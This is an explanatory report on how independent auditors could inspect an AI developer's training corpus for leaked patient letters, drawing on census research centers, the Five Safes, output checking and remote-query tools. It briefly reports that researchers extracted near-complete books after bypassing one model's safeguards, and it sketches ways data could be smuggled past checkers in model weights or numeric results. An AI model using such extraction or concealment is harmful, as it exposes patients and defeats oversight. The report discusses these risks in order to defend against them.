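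The system came under strain in 2025 and 2026. The Census Bureau lost at least 15 per cent of its staff in 2025, Newsday reported. In early 2026 the research firm SSRS surveyed more than 500 users of federal data. In its *EMERGE Public Data User Survey Report* (2026), 54 per cent said changes to federal statistics had seriously affected their work, and another 39 per cent reported a minor effect. Some said approvals for restricted data that used to take days now took months, according to The Census Project's *What Do Public Data Users Actually Need Right Now?* (2026). The survey covered users of all kinds of federal data, so the percentages don't measure the centers' performance.

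Some datasets also became unavailable. The Independent Budget Office found in December 2025 that researchers could no longer get the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's data, and that the National Center for Education Statistics had stopped taking new proposals. The office also listed the IRS's statistics division as closed to proposals, but that closure applied to a separate research program. It did not affect requests for tax data through the centers, according to the IRS's *2025 Joint Statistical Research Program application window postponed*.

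In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau from adding random noise to its published statistics, which rules out the differential privacy it used for the 2020 census. Outside researchers at the centers may still use these methods if they include the required disclaimer, according to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). In August, the Bureau was still reviewing how the order applies to projects that outside researchers share with Bureau staff, according to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026). An auditor should therefore get the rules for output checks fixed in writing for the length of the audit, since an authority above the data holder could change them partway through.

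The Bureau does not seem to publish a count of breaches, so outsiders can't judge how well these controls work. Its handbook sets out the penalties for a breach. A researcher who releases a result without approval is suspended, even if reviewers would have cleared it. A second offence brings a one-year ban on new projects, and a third brings a lifetime ban. Someone who reveals protected information loses sworn status immediately and may be prosecuted. Two breaches within 12 months can close a center.

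### What an audit could borrow

The centers guard against the disrupted files and missing logs that caused trouble in the New York case. The Bureau logs activity and backs up its servers, and researchers who lose a file can ask staff to restore it. The Bureau keeps each project's files available for two years after the project ends, then archives them on tape. If the logs and files from an audit of the "clinical notes" feature were kept the same way, a second auditor could repeat the audit after someone disputed the result.

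A standing review board would also help, because its members would know the rules and could compare new requests with earlier decisions. The disclaimer is worth copying too, because it lets the Bureau approve a paper's release without endorsing its conclusions. A developer could use one to approve the release of an audit report it disagrees with.

The oath is harder to copy. A developer can make an auditor sign a contract and sue over a leak, but only a legislature could make a leak punishable by prison, as Title 13 does. An auditor who reads leaked patient records might welcome such a law, because it could also state clearly that authorised auditors are allowed to read them.

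Title 13 lets the Census Bureau swear in experts, contractors, and people whom federal law requires to "audit, inspect, or investigate" its activities. The provision for auditors is a better model for auditing an AI developer than an economist's research project, but it depends on a law that requires the audit.

### What would have to change

The largest difference is what the data holder could lose. The Bureau benefits when an economist finds mistakes in its business records, but an auditor who finds real patients among the 4,000 clinical documents may give those patients grounds to sue the developer.

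Some of the Bureau's approval criteria would therefore be dangerous if a developer used them. Every project must benefit the Bureau and support its ability to maintain public trust, and nobody has a right to be admitted. A developer with the same powers could reject the clinical notes audit by arguing that a bad result would damage trust in the company. Audits should instead be required to benefit the public, and someone other than the developer should decide whether they do.

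The output check has the same weakness. Bureau employees can review results fairly because the check protects survey respondents, and the Bureau usually has little to gain by blocking a finding. A developer's employees would be deciding whether evidence against their employer could be released. The reviewers should therefore not work for the developer. The developer could still ask them to remove a trade secret, but it should have to give a reason within a few days.

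The Bureau won't release results that fall outside the approved project. Under the same rule, an auditor who came across a folder of stolen passports while checking the "clinical notes" feature couldn't report it outside the room. The reporting terms in the audit agreement should therefore also make an exception for serious discoveries beyond the audit's scope.

The ban on enforcement would also have to be narrower. It exists because people answer surveys on the promise that nobody will use their answers against them. Patients whose letters leaked deserve similar protection, so an insurer should never be able to use the audit against them. But there's no reason to protect the developer this way, and a regulator should be able to act on the auditor's findings.

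The disclosure rules are designed for data in fixed columns. A reviewer can check that a sales total covers enough firms to be safe to release, but a minimum count can't protect a passage from a discharge letter, which describes one patient. The Bureau also treats whether a person or business appears in its data as confidential, but an audit's main finding may be that the training data includes a particular hospital's letters.

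Small counts also cause problems. Suppose the reviewers required at least ten patients behind any published count, and the auditor found letters about three. Under the census approach, the auditor would withhold the number, even though a leak of letters about three patients is serious. The auditor could instead publish that the corpus contains letters about one to nine patients, and give the exact number to a regulator and the hospital in confidence.

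The reviewers would also need different rules for different documents. They could let the auditor quote a few lines from a hospital drama or a textbook where copyright law allows it, but require patients' letters to be paraphrased. The p-percent rule could be useful for licensed material, because if one publisher supplied almost all the textbooks, its competitors could use a published total to estimate how many it had licensed to the developer.

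The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* lists programs such as R, Stata and Python, which suit tables of numbers better than running a large language model. An AI audit could use more suitable computers, though, because the thin client allows them to be somewhere other than the room. A university could provide the room and the supervisor while the documents and the model stay on the developer's machines, which have the graphics processors. The developer would then control the servers, as the Bureau does, so the university should keep its own copy of the logs.

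Audits would have to start sooner, because the developer might replace the model during a wait of seven or eight months. The Bureau investigates researchers after approving their projects, but an audit program could investigate a pool of auditors in advance and renew their status every year. The program could also approve standard procedures ahead of time, such as drawing and sorting a random sample of the documents on which a feature fires. Reviewers would then only have to approve the feature and the sample when a new model needed checking.

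The fast route for partial results would suit audits especially well, because the reviewers could clear a one-sentence finding on whether the sample contained any real patient records within a day or two. The hospital could then start warning patients while the detailed counts were still under review.

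## How would the Five Safes apply to an audit of training data?

The census centers vet the project, the researcher, the room and the results separately. Many statistical offices and health-data services organise such controls under a framework called the Five Safes. Felix Ritchie developed it in 2002 at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS), which was planning a secure facility for academic researchers. The version that went to the ONS board in early 2003 had four dimensions (projects, people, settings and outputs). By 2008 it had a fifth, data, so that it could also describe files that anyone may download. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces this history and compares the controls on a dataset released in different ways.

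| Dimension | Question | Public file | Secure setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this use lawful, ethical and sensible? | No control | Staff review an application |
| People | Will the users handle the data properly? | No control | Compulsory training |
| Settings | Does the facility prevent misuse and mistakes? | No control | Isolated computers |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal someone's data? | No control | Staff review every result |
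| Data | Is the level of detail right? | Full anonymisation | Removal of names and other direct identifiers |

The data in a public file must be safe on its own, because nobody controls who downloads it or why. A secure setting can hold far more detailed records because its other controls are strong. A file that researchers download under licence falls in between. Its owner removes some detail because users can be careless or forgetful, as the Five Safes website explains.

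*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) distinguishes the data that a few approved people see from the outputs that reach the public. An audit needs the same distinction, because it may be acceptable for an auditor to read a patient's letter but not to include it in the report.

### Can anyone measure "safe"?

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, argue that the framework has no objective standard of safety. An organisation can declare its data safe without showing that nobody could re-identify the people in it. The framework doesn't favour methods with mathematical guarantees over weaker ones, or require anyone to reassess the risk as new data becomes available elsewhere. They also reject the idea that strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another. They compare the framework to a house of cards, because an untrustworthy person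 can defeat a secure room by memorising what is on the screen.

Green and Ritchie call the first objection a straw man, because the dimensions are scales and nobody has to reach absolute safety on any of them. They oppose scoring the dimensions with numbers because an ethical project and a secure computer can't be measured in a common unit, and because the controls affect each other. A badly designed system, for example, makes even trained people err. Estimates of disclosure risk also rest on guesses about what an attacker knows and wants. Green and Ritchie accept that people can use the framework badly, and they consider it meaningless for an organisation to call itself "Five Safes compliant".

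Both sides agree that the dimensions depend on each other, but they disagree about whether expert judgement is good enough without a fixed standard. Judgement may be enough for a statistical office, which wants researchers to use its data. Relying on it is riskier with an AI developer, which could use the same discretion to call any embarrassing result unsafe. An audit agreement should therefore turn the five questions into specific rules, with numbers where possible, before the auditor sees anything.

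### A protocol for the clinical notes

The approved question could be whether the 4,000 documents include real patients' records, and what kinds of sources they came from. The auditor could see the source records for all 4,000 and read a random sample of 117, but could not look up a named person. Bailie and Gong describe the framework as one for statistical uses, which are meant to describe a population and not the particular people in the data. The audit only partly fits this description, because a single real record would matter. The approval should therefore allow the auditor to confirm with a hospital that a letter is real, which statistical projects usually forbid.

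The people with access could be two auditors and a medical records specialist who can tell a real discharge letter from a textbook example. Someone other than the developer should accredit them. Culnane and colleagues note that many breaches come from curiosity about a neighbour or a partner, and that people are less tempted when they expect to be caught. The system should therefore log every document anyone opens, and nobody should read letters from a hospital where they have worked.

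The documents would stay on the developer's machines. The auditors could request counts from their own offices, but they should read the letters in a supervised room, because anyone working at home can photograph the screen.

Ritchie has suggested deciding the level of detail after everything else is clear. In this audit, the developer's software would replace the names of people, hospitals and publishers, along with addresses and exact dates, with consistent codes such as "Hospital 12". The two auditors would sort the masked documents. Only the specialist would see the originals, and only for documents the auditors thought might be real. Parts of the corpus unrelated to the question, such as licensed news archives, would stay closed.

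The public would get the findings after an output check. If the letters were real, the hospital would also get enough detail to identify and warn its patients. Green and Ritchie describe a similar proposal, "safe return", from a British health-data group. It would let a secure setting send results back to the original data holder so that doctors could act on them.

### What could each result reveal?

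Existing output rules don't suit audits of training data. *Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy* (Ball, 2025) sets out the rules of an NHS secure setting in the north of England. Researchers there must suppress any count under 10, and they can't take out free-text summaries or trained AI models. Under those rules, an auditor could report that a feature of the model activates on 4,000 documents but might not be able to say what the feature is.

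A short, general label for a feature, such as "clinical notes", is usually harmless. But a model that writes labels from top-activating examples may copy details from them, and a label like "letters about a Leeds firefighter with Huntington's disease" could identify a patient. The checker could refuse labels that contain names, places, dates or quotations, and require each label to fit documents about at least ten patients. It could also ask for "nursing textbooks" instead of "Publisher 3's nursing textbooks", which would reveal a licensing deal.

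Readers can subtract one published count from another, a risk the census reviewers also guard against. If an auditor publishes that the feature fires on 4,000 documents, of which 3,997 come from outside Hospital 12, anyone can work out that three came from that hospital. Counts at different feature-score thresholds create a similar risk. Suppose 4,000 documents score above 5.0 and 3,999 score above 5.1. Someone who has the model, the autoencoder and a copy of a patient's letter could find that the letter scores 5.05, and take the drop in the count as evidence that it was in the training data. The checker could fix a few thresholds in advance and refuse any others. Adding noise to the counts would also help.

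Checkers should count patients, not documents. Twelve letters would pass a minimum of ten even if they were all about the same person.

A list of the features that fire on a single document can reveal private information. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) tested how well an attacker could reconstruct images from activations in which most values were zero. Most of the leakage, including people's identities, came from which positions were active, and the values themselves added little. The experiments used images, so they don't show how much text an attacker could recover. But if the features active on a patient's record were labeled "amputation", "Portuguese" and "fishing industry", a reader would learn a lot about the patient without any reconstruction. The checker should treat such a list like the document itself and release only totals over many patients.

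The passages that activate a feature most strongly are the most useful evidence for its label, but quoting them poses the greatest risk to patients' privacy. The auditor could instead write an imaginary letter, run it through the model and publish it with its activation score. Readers could then see what activates the feature without seeing anyone's record. The auditor should also report how the score compares with those of the real passages, because readers might otherwise assume the invented letter is typical.

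Some real phrases are safe to quote because they occur in many patients' notes. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) found that much of what medical language models reproduced word for word was standard text of this kind. Other passages were medically revealing and specific to one patient, and 37.5 per cent of these recurred in several notes about that patient, probably because staff had copied them from one note to the next. A checker could therefore count patients instead of notes, and allow a phrase only if it appears in the records of at least ten patients.

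For textbooks and scripts, the audit should limit the total amount quoted from each work across all features. If 500 features each quoted a different hundred words from the same textbook, the report would reproduce 50,000 words of it, even if each excerpt seemed harmless on its own.

A ranked list of influential documents shows that each document on it was in the corpus. Listing a leaked letter could therefore disclose information about a patient, and listing a book could provide evidence for a lawsuit against the developer. The ranking is also unreliable enough that it could identify the wrong source. The auditor could publish only how many of the top 1,000 documents came from each kind of source, such as 620 textbook pages, 300 scripts and 80 unidentified notes, and leave the full list with a third party for a regulator or a second auditor to check. The developer shouldn't be able to block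 the summary just because it would interest a publisher's lawyers.

### Releasing a probe or an autoencoder

An auditor may also want to publish something trained on the documents, such as a probe that separates real notes from fictional ones. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations, and it is typically a form of regression. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) reports that output checkers usually treat regression coefficients as safe because each one summarises many records. But a probe on this model would have 5,000 coefficients, so if it were trained on only 100 real notes, it could fit every one exactly.

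The mathematics shows how such a probe could leak. With common training methods, its weights w are a sum of the activations of its training documents:

w = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

where hᵢ is the list of activations for document i and aᵢ is how much that document counts. If n is small, someone with the model and a copy of a letter could compute the letter's activations and test whether they overlap with w more than those of similar letters do. The auditor could reduce the risk by training the probe on five or ten features instead of all 5,000 activations. The checker should also rule out some types of classifier altogether. Support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers store some of their training examples, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, so the file itself could contain data from patients' notes.

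An autoencoder with 5,000 activations and 40,000 features is much bigger, with about 400 million weights. British researchers have studied this kind of problem because scientists increasingly want to take trained models out of trusted research environments, the British name for secure settings that hold health records and other sensitive data. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that existing output rules did not deal with trained models satisfactorily. The GRAIMATTER project then drafted recommendations, published in *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022). The project found that nobody can tell whether a model could reveal sensitive data by looking at it, according to *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models* (Reel, Cole and Jefferson).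 It recommended that staff attack each model before release, as a hacker would, and accept that some models may never be safe to release.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, software that attacks a model to test whether it leaks training data. One attack tests whether a given person's record was in the training data. Another hides one value in a record, such as a diagnosis, and checks whether the model confidently fills it in. A good model will sometimes guess correctly from general medical patterns, so the software compares training records with records the model has never seen. If the attack succeeds on 6 per cent of training records and 2 per cent of the others, the ratio is 3, and any ratio above 1 counts as a leak.

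Staff should look at the worst results as well as the average, because a model can expose a few people even when almost everyone else is protected. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about models trained on health records. For an autoencoder, the checker could compare how accurately it reconstructs activations from its training documents with how accurately it reconstructs those from similar documents it has not seen, and then examine the patients for whom the gap is largest.

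Secure settings still disagree about whether to release models. In April 2025, the policy of UK LLC, which holds data from long-running British health studies, was to let no AI models in or out. Eastern England SDE (2026) has a procedure for releasing models that pass SACRO-ML's tests, and DARE UK's *VISTA* reports that the same service has exported outputs from trained models. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the checks to the likelihood of an attack and the harm a leak would do. It also suggests letting outsiders query a model without receiving a copy. None of these approaches is a tested standard for sparse autoencoders.

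An auditor could also hide documents in an autoencoder on purpose. At 1,000 tokens each and four bytes per token, the 4,000 documents come to 16 megabytes. They would fit in the last binary digit of about a third of the autoencoder's weights, and changing those digits would hardly affect how it works. Ritchie and colleagues found no evidence of this kind of misuse in secure settings, but they consider it a more realistic threat for trained models than for tables. The checker could round the weights to erase their last digits, or have someone else rerun the auditor's training code and release that copy.

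The auditor can often avoid the problem more easily by publishing an autoencoder trained on public text. If that autoencoder lacks the "clinical notes" feature, the auditor could publish only the feature's direction from the original autoencoder, a list of 5,000 numbers, after testing it like a probe.

The risk from these files depends on who has the model. Without it, an outsider can't compute a letter's activations or compare them with anything. But a developer might publish the weights later, and a result that was safe to release would then be less safe. Culnane and colleagues' complaint about one-off risk assessments applies here, so checkers should assume that the model will eventually be public.

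### How much training text can people recover from a model?

The language model itself can leak more training data than anything the auditor produces from it. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover eleven copyrighted books from four commercial models. Most attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less, but after bypassing one model's safeguards, they recovered almost the full text of two books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

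Fine-tuning can bring out more memorised text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes training models to expand plot summaries into full text, then testing them on other books. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's work reproduced books by more than 30 unrelated authors, including single passages of over 460 words and, in some cases, more than 80 per cent of a book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) adds that such a test has to measure text from the model's earlier training, not from the fine-tuning examples. It also says that fine-tuning could very plausibly reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorised text.

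These results concern books, many of which are widely quoted or appear several times in a corpus. A leaked letter that appears once may be much harder to recover. Auditors could also mistake a good guess for memorization. If the model continues "type 2 diabetes, started on" with "metformin", the answer may only reflect what doctors usually prescribe. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, developed tests meant to distinguish memorization from such guesses in health-record models.

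An auditor who holds the weights of the "clinical notes" model and can fine-tune it may be able to recover some of the restricted data without entering the secure setting. The agreement should specify whether the auditor may attempt this. Any text the model generates during the audit, including notes generated when the auditor strengthens the feature, should also go through the output check. The developer could search the corpus for long passages that match the text before it leaves the secure setting. Any version of the model that the auditor fine-tunes on the 4,000 documents should stay there.

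### Could human checkers keep up?

Output checkers are already busy. At the ONS, two people independently review every output from a service that supports more than 800 projects, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* (Smith, Albashir and colleagues, 2023) reports that checks can take more than ten days at some busy sites, and that checking trained models usually takes longer. The NHS policy described earlier asks each research team to submit no more than five outputs a week. At that rate, releasing 40,000 feature labels one at a time would take more than 150 years.

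An auditor could put all the labels in one file, but somebody would still have to read them. At two minutes per label, two independent checkers would need about 2,700 hours combined, or roughly a year and a half of one person's working time. Reading ten quoted passages per feature, at a minute each, would add another 13,000 hours.

Software can do some of this work. The SACRO toolkit groups statistical results with the same risks into classes, so one set of rules covers both frequency tables and pie charts. It marks each result as a pass, a fail or a case for review. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes the toolkit as an aid to human checkers, not a replacement. When a secure setting in Scotland tried the toolkit on results from past projects, it was as accurate as a human checker. Interpretability results could have their own classes,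 such as labels, counts and quotations. But the toolkit can't yet solve the subtraction problem, which Smith and colleagues call a major headache for every secure setting.

Prose is also harder to check than a table. A project at the University of Aberdeen worked on semi-automated ways to find identifying information in doctors' letters and discharge summaries, and similar tools could flag risky labels and quotations. Suppose a tool cleared 38,000 of the 40,000 labels and left 2,000 for people to check. Two checkers could read those in under two weeks each. They could also test the tool by reading 300 of the labels it had cleared. As with the spot check of the developer's scores, finding no mistakes would make an error rate above 1 per cent unlikely, but as many as 380 bad labels could remain.

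Auditors rarely need to publish that much. They can search all 40,000 features inside the secure setting and ask to release only those relevant to the approved question. For the clinical notes, that might mean releasing one label, half a dozen counts and three invented letters, which two people could check in an afternoon.

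## Can the auditor send code instead of entering the room?

Much of the clinical notes audit, such as scoring documents, counting them by source and drawing a random sample, doesn't require anyone to look at the text. The auditor could therefore write the program in their own office and have the developer run it on the real data, an arrangement called a remote query. The auditor would receive only approved results.

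### From mock data to an answer

PySyft, a free software library from the non-profit OpenMined, was built for queries of this kind. OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024) describes how the developer first sets up two servers. One sits inside the company's network and holds the real data. The other is open to the auditor and holds mock data, which has the same structure but invented content. For example, if each real record has a text, a web address, a collection date and a source, each mock record has the same four fields. The two servers aren't connected, so an employee has to carry requests and results between them.

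The auditor writes a program, tests it on the mock data until it works, and submits it with a description of the question it answers. An employee of the developer reads the code, tries it on the mock data, and approves it or asks for changes. The employee then runs the approved program on the real data and checks the result before sending it to the auditor.

Sending code is more flexible than using a search page, which handles only the queries its designers expected. But in OpenMined's 2023 tutorial *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, the developer's employee runs the code and looks at the real result before accepting the request, so a developer who follows it knows the answer before agreeing to release it.

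Researchers used PySyft on social media companies' data before anyone tried it on a training corpus. In 2023, four outside researchers used it to send queries about the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, according to the UK government's case study *OpenMined*. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that one team found Dailymotion's algorithm does not disproportionately favour suggestive videos. The Dailymotion data was a table of videos with their titles, tags and how strongly the algorithm recommended them, which is far easier to imitate than 10 billion documents.

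### The trial on training data

The closest known trial on training data is a demonstration by OpenMined and EleutherAI, which OpenMined published on October 31, 2024. EleutherAI played the developer and held more than 200,000 documents, according to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*. Most were ordinary web pages, but the rest included a private dataset from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) with a lot of material on three organisms.

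The organisms were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which rarely harms healthy adults. An outside evaluator who could not read the documents had to find out whether they covered these organisms.

The evaluator's program used TF-IDF, a standard method of keyword search. In its basic form, the weight of a word w in a document d is

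weight(w, d) = f(w, d) × log(N / n(w))

where f(w, d) is how often the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents, and n(w) is the number that contain the word. "The" occurs in almost every document, so its logarithm is close to zero. A word found in only 20 of 200,000 documents has a logarithm of about 9, so a single mention counts for a lot.

EleutherAI and OpenMined knew which documents were relevant, so they could measure the search's accuracy. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned. The last two columns are estimates from the published figures, assuming exactly 200,000 documents.

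| Search term | Share returned | Precision | Recall | Number returned | Number relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 20 | 16 |
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 | 60 | 7 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 60 | 13 |

OpenMined suggests that "subtilis" did well because people write it in fewer ways than the other names. "RSV" is also the usual abbreviation for a translation of the Bible, which may explain some of its false hits. Many of the documents the searches missed were about products and reagents (chemicals used in laboratory tests).

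OpenMined's report also says that the evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents, which is hard to reconcile with its own table. Based on the table's percentages, the three searches returned about 140 documents in total, counting repeats, and at least 110 after allowing for rounding. The number of distinct documents could be near 60 only if the searches for RSV and influenza returned almost exactly the same ones. The 60 may instead be the count for one search.

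The evaluator received a summary of the results but none of the documents. EleutherAI inspected everything first. OpenMined suggests that a developer could also release a few documents so that the evaluator could work out why a search had failed.

The search was good enough for its aim, which was to determine whether the material was present. With a recall of 0.57, it would miss any one relevant document 43 per cent of the time. If there were ten relevant documents and the misses were independent, it would miss all ten only about once in 4,600 attempts. In practice, the misses are often not independent, because a search can miss a whole group of documents for the same reason.

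The search for RSV wrongly returned about 53 documents out of 200,000. At the same rate, it would wrongly return more than 2.5 million out of 10 billion.

OpenMined acknowledges that it's hard to tell how well a search works on data the evaluator can't see, and advises evaluators to test the search on other data first. It also leaves to future work a way to prove that the holder ran the agreed code on the promised data. The trial is also a limited guide to the clinical notes audit, because nobody ran a language model over the documents or looked at a feature, and EleutherAI was a willing partner with little to lose from the result.

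There seems to be no later published trial on training data. Work since then has concentrated on testing models. In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to collaborate with OpenMined on evaluations in which data, models or test questions stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describe how, in August, outside organisations used PySyft to test a Gemini model with prompts that Google could not see. Those organisations did not examine the model's training data.

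### Health records, library books and tax returns

Medical researchers already routinely use remote queries. OpenSAFELY, a platform built by the Bennett Institute at Oxford, lets them analyse the family doctors' records of more than 99 per cent of people in England. By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used it for more than 200 projects, according to OpenSAFELY (2026).

A researcher writes code using randomly generated dummy data, then submits the code to the platform, which runs it where the records are stored. The researcher sees only summary tables and graphs. At least two trained people check any result before it leaves the secure system, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). A public website lists every job, who requested it and when it ran. Researchers can keep their code private at first, but they must publish it when they share their results or within 12 months of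 first running it on real records, whichever comes first, according to Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*. They found 59 completed papers from the platform, and all of them had published code, compared with less than 0.5 per cent of medical research papers generally.

Training data lacks the structure that lets researchers send code to OpenSAFELY instead of viewing its records. Those records use standard codes for diagnoses and drugs, so a researcher studying asthma can search for the asthma codes. The database leaves out free text, which makes up most of a language model's corpus. In 2023 researchers could use only pre-specified variables and could not run arbitrary queries, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*.

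The platform relies heavily on this structure, as the institute found when adapting it for schools. Schools have no shared codes for special needs or types of extra teaching, and the database was still changing, so the pilot went back to a simpler query tool. Bennett Institute's *What we learned when we took OpenSAFELY from GP data to schools* (2026) adds that publishing detailed local codes too early could expose sensitive information, so only approved users see the outputs for now. Code written for a training corpus could likewise reveal a licensing deal by mentioning a folder called "nursing_publisher_3".

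HathiTrust, the library partnership that won the 2014 copyright case, instead gives researchers virtual machines called Data Capsules, which have two modes. In maintenance mode, the researcher can install software from the internet but can't open the protected books. In secure mode, the researcher can open the books but has no internet access. Staff review any results the researcher wants to take out.

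Researchers using a capsule can develop a program on the real text and look at the passages it handles incorrectly. HathiTrust's rules forbid them to read substantial parts of a copyrighted book for its content, but using a capsule is still more like entering the room than sending code. An auditor could use one for the textbooks and drama scripts, but it would be a poor choice for patient letters because the auditor could open them.

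Statistical agencies have tried to give researchers better practice data instead. The US Census Bureau made synthetic versions of some survey and business records by fitting a statistical model to the real records and generating artificial ones with similar patterns. Researchers developed their code on the synthetic records, and Bureau staff then reran it on the real ones and released the checked results. A system that reruns code this way is called a validation server. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has worked with the IRS on a similar system for tax data.

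Synthetic records let an economist see roughly what a result will look like before asking for the real one. OpenSAFELY's dummy data can't do that because its designers generate it without using the real records. It therefore reveals nothing private, but it also doesn't reflect how variables relate to one another, as Nab and colleagues point out. A developer could train a small model on the 4,000 clinical documents to produce synthetic ones, but that model might repeat parts of real patients' letters.

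AI companies have also limited what their own researchers see. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to remove personal details from users' messages, then sorted the messages with automated classifiers. Nobody read the messages during the analysis. The researchers linked accounts to employment data in a data clean room, a system that combines records from different organisations and releases only totals, to see how use varied by occupation. They reported no results for groups of fewer than 100 users. Several of the researchers worked with OpenAI, so this wasn't an independent audit, but an auditor could use the same methods.

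For example, a hospital and a developer could put their documents in a clean room and learn how many of the 4,000 match the hospital's letters, without showing each other their files. They would need a minimum lower than 100, though, or the clean room would hide a leak of three letters.

### Searching for something nobody expected

Mock data can't reproduce problems in the real data that nobody anticipated. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* warns that the mock records may contain diagnosis codes that have the right format but don't exist. A program that searches for a real diagnosis then finds no matching records. The real records can also be messier than the mock ones, with address start dates that fall before the patient's birth.

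This problem is worse for text. If the mock documents include neat English discharge letters, the auditor will write a program that finds letters like those. If it returns zero matches, the corpus may contain no patient records, or the records may be in Portuguese, or a scanner may have put a space between every letter.

The auditor could start by asking for a description of the corpus, including its languages, file formats and share of garbled pages. The Bennett Institute's *Messy data to meaningful insights* (2026) recommends planning data-cleaning decisions, as far as possible, before seeing the real data. For instance, the auditor and developer could agree in advance to run garbled pages through a repair program instead of dropping them.

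A third party could also add 50 invented letters, in several languages and layouts, to the copy of the corpus that the program runs on. If the program finds 40 of them, it probably finds about 80 per cent of similar letters. But it could still miss real letters in a layout that the third party didn't think to include, and the test would not reveal this.

Exploring the data remotely is also slow. An auditor in the room who notices something odd can open the next document within seconds, but a remote auditor has to send each new question for review. If each review took seven business days, the time OpenAI had to answer a print request in the New York case, ten rounds would take 14 weeks. Nab and colleagues accept that researchers may find it harder and slower to solve problems when they can't look at the data.

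### What the developer learns from the code

The developer's reviewer finds out from the code what the auditor is looking for. This does little harm in the running case, because the developer already knows about the "clinical notes" feature. But if the auditor suspected that the corpus contained letters from a particular hospital, a developer who saw that hospital's name in the code could delete the letters before approving the query.

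Hiding the code creates a different risk, because the developer can't check whether the program leaks text from the training data. The program could return an average feature score to 15 decimal places, with a seven-letter surname encoded in the last ten, and the number would look ordinary.

In a 2024 exercise with Anthropic, the UK institute hid its test questions by using a secure enclave, hardware that runs code in isolation, but Anthropic could still read the code. According to Beers and Toner, OpenMined was working in early 2025 on ways for researchers to keep their code private. A neutral reviewer who promised secrecy to both sides could check that the program doesn't secretly copy out data, without telling the developer what the program is for.

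The auditor could also hide which feature it cares about by requesting counts by source for 500 features at once. The extra features would add little computation, because most of the computation in a feature check goes into running the model, and the autoencoder then computes all 40,000 features together. The developer would probably guess which feature mattered once the auditor asked to see documents, but the counts would already be on record.

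Other researchers need the code to check the audit, so the auditor should publish it eventually. OpenSAFELY's 12-month limit for publishing code would usually leave enough time to finish the audit first. The auditor may have to remove folder names and patients' details from the published version.

The developer can also refuse the auditor's questions. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to early 2025, OpenMined's system let the owner approve or refuse each question. NHS England similarly decides which OpenSAFELY projects to approve, and charges £25,000 for each, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). But NHS England rarely has as much to lose from a study of asthma treatment as a developer has from a finding of leaked records.

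An audit agreement could require the developer to approve or reject the auditor's code before running it on real data, and after that allow it to remove only the details that the output rules cover. This would prevent the developer from approving the code and then withholding an embarrassing result. The agreement wouldn't prevent the developer from running the code privately first, or from running it on altered data. OpenMined acknowledges that with PySyft's simplest setup, the auditor has to trust that the data is genuine.

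### Which checks could the auditor run remotely?

An absence check works well remotely if somebody already has the text to search for, as a hospital might have sentences from a known leak. An open-ended search for any patient record is much weaker. If it finds nothing, the auditor should report what the program looked for and how many of the invented letters it caught, rather than claim that the corpus contains no patient records.

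Attribution methods are programs too, so the developer can run an origin check for the auditor and return counts by source. But the auditor may not be able to interpret the counts. If 700 of the 1,000 most influential documents are labeled "other web pages", someone will have to read some of them to find out what they have in common.

A label check is the easiest of the three to adapt. The auditor can train a classifier on public textbooks, drama scripts and invented patient notes, test it on examples it hasn't seen, and send it to the developer. In words, the query for the "clinical notes" feature could be:

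1. Count the documents in the corpus on which the feature's activity passes the agreed threshold.
2. Look up where each of these documents came from, and count those from publishers' files, script websites, other web pages and unknown sources.
3. Have the classifier sort each document as a patient record, textbook, fiction or unclear, and count each group.
4. Put the 50 invented letters through the same steps, and report separately how many pass the threshold and how many the classifier recognises as patient records.
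5. Copy every document classed as a patient record or unclear to a locked folder, along with 100 of the others chosen at random.
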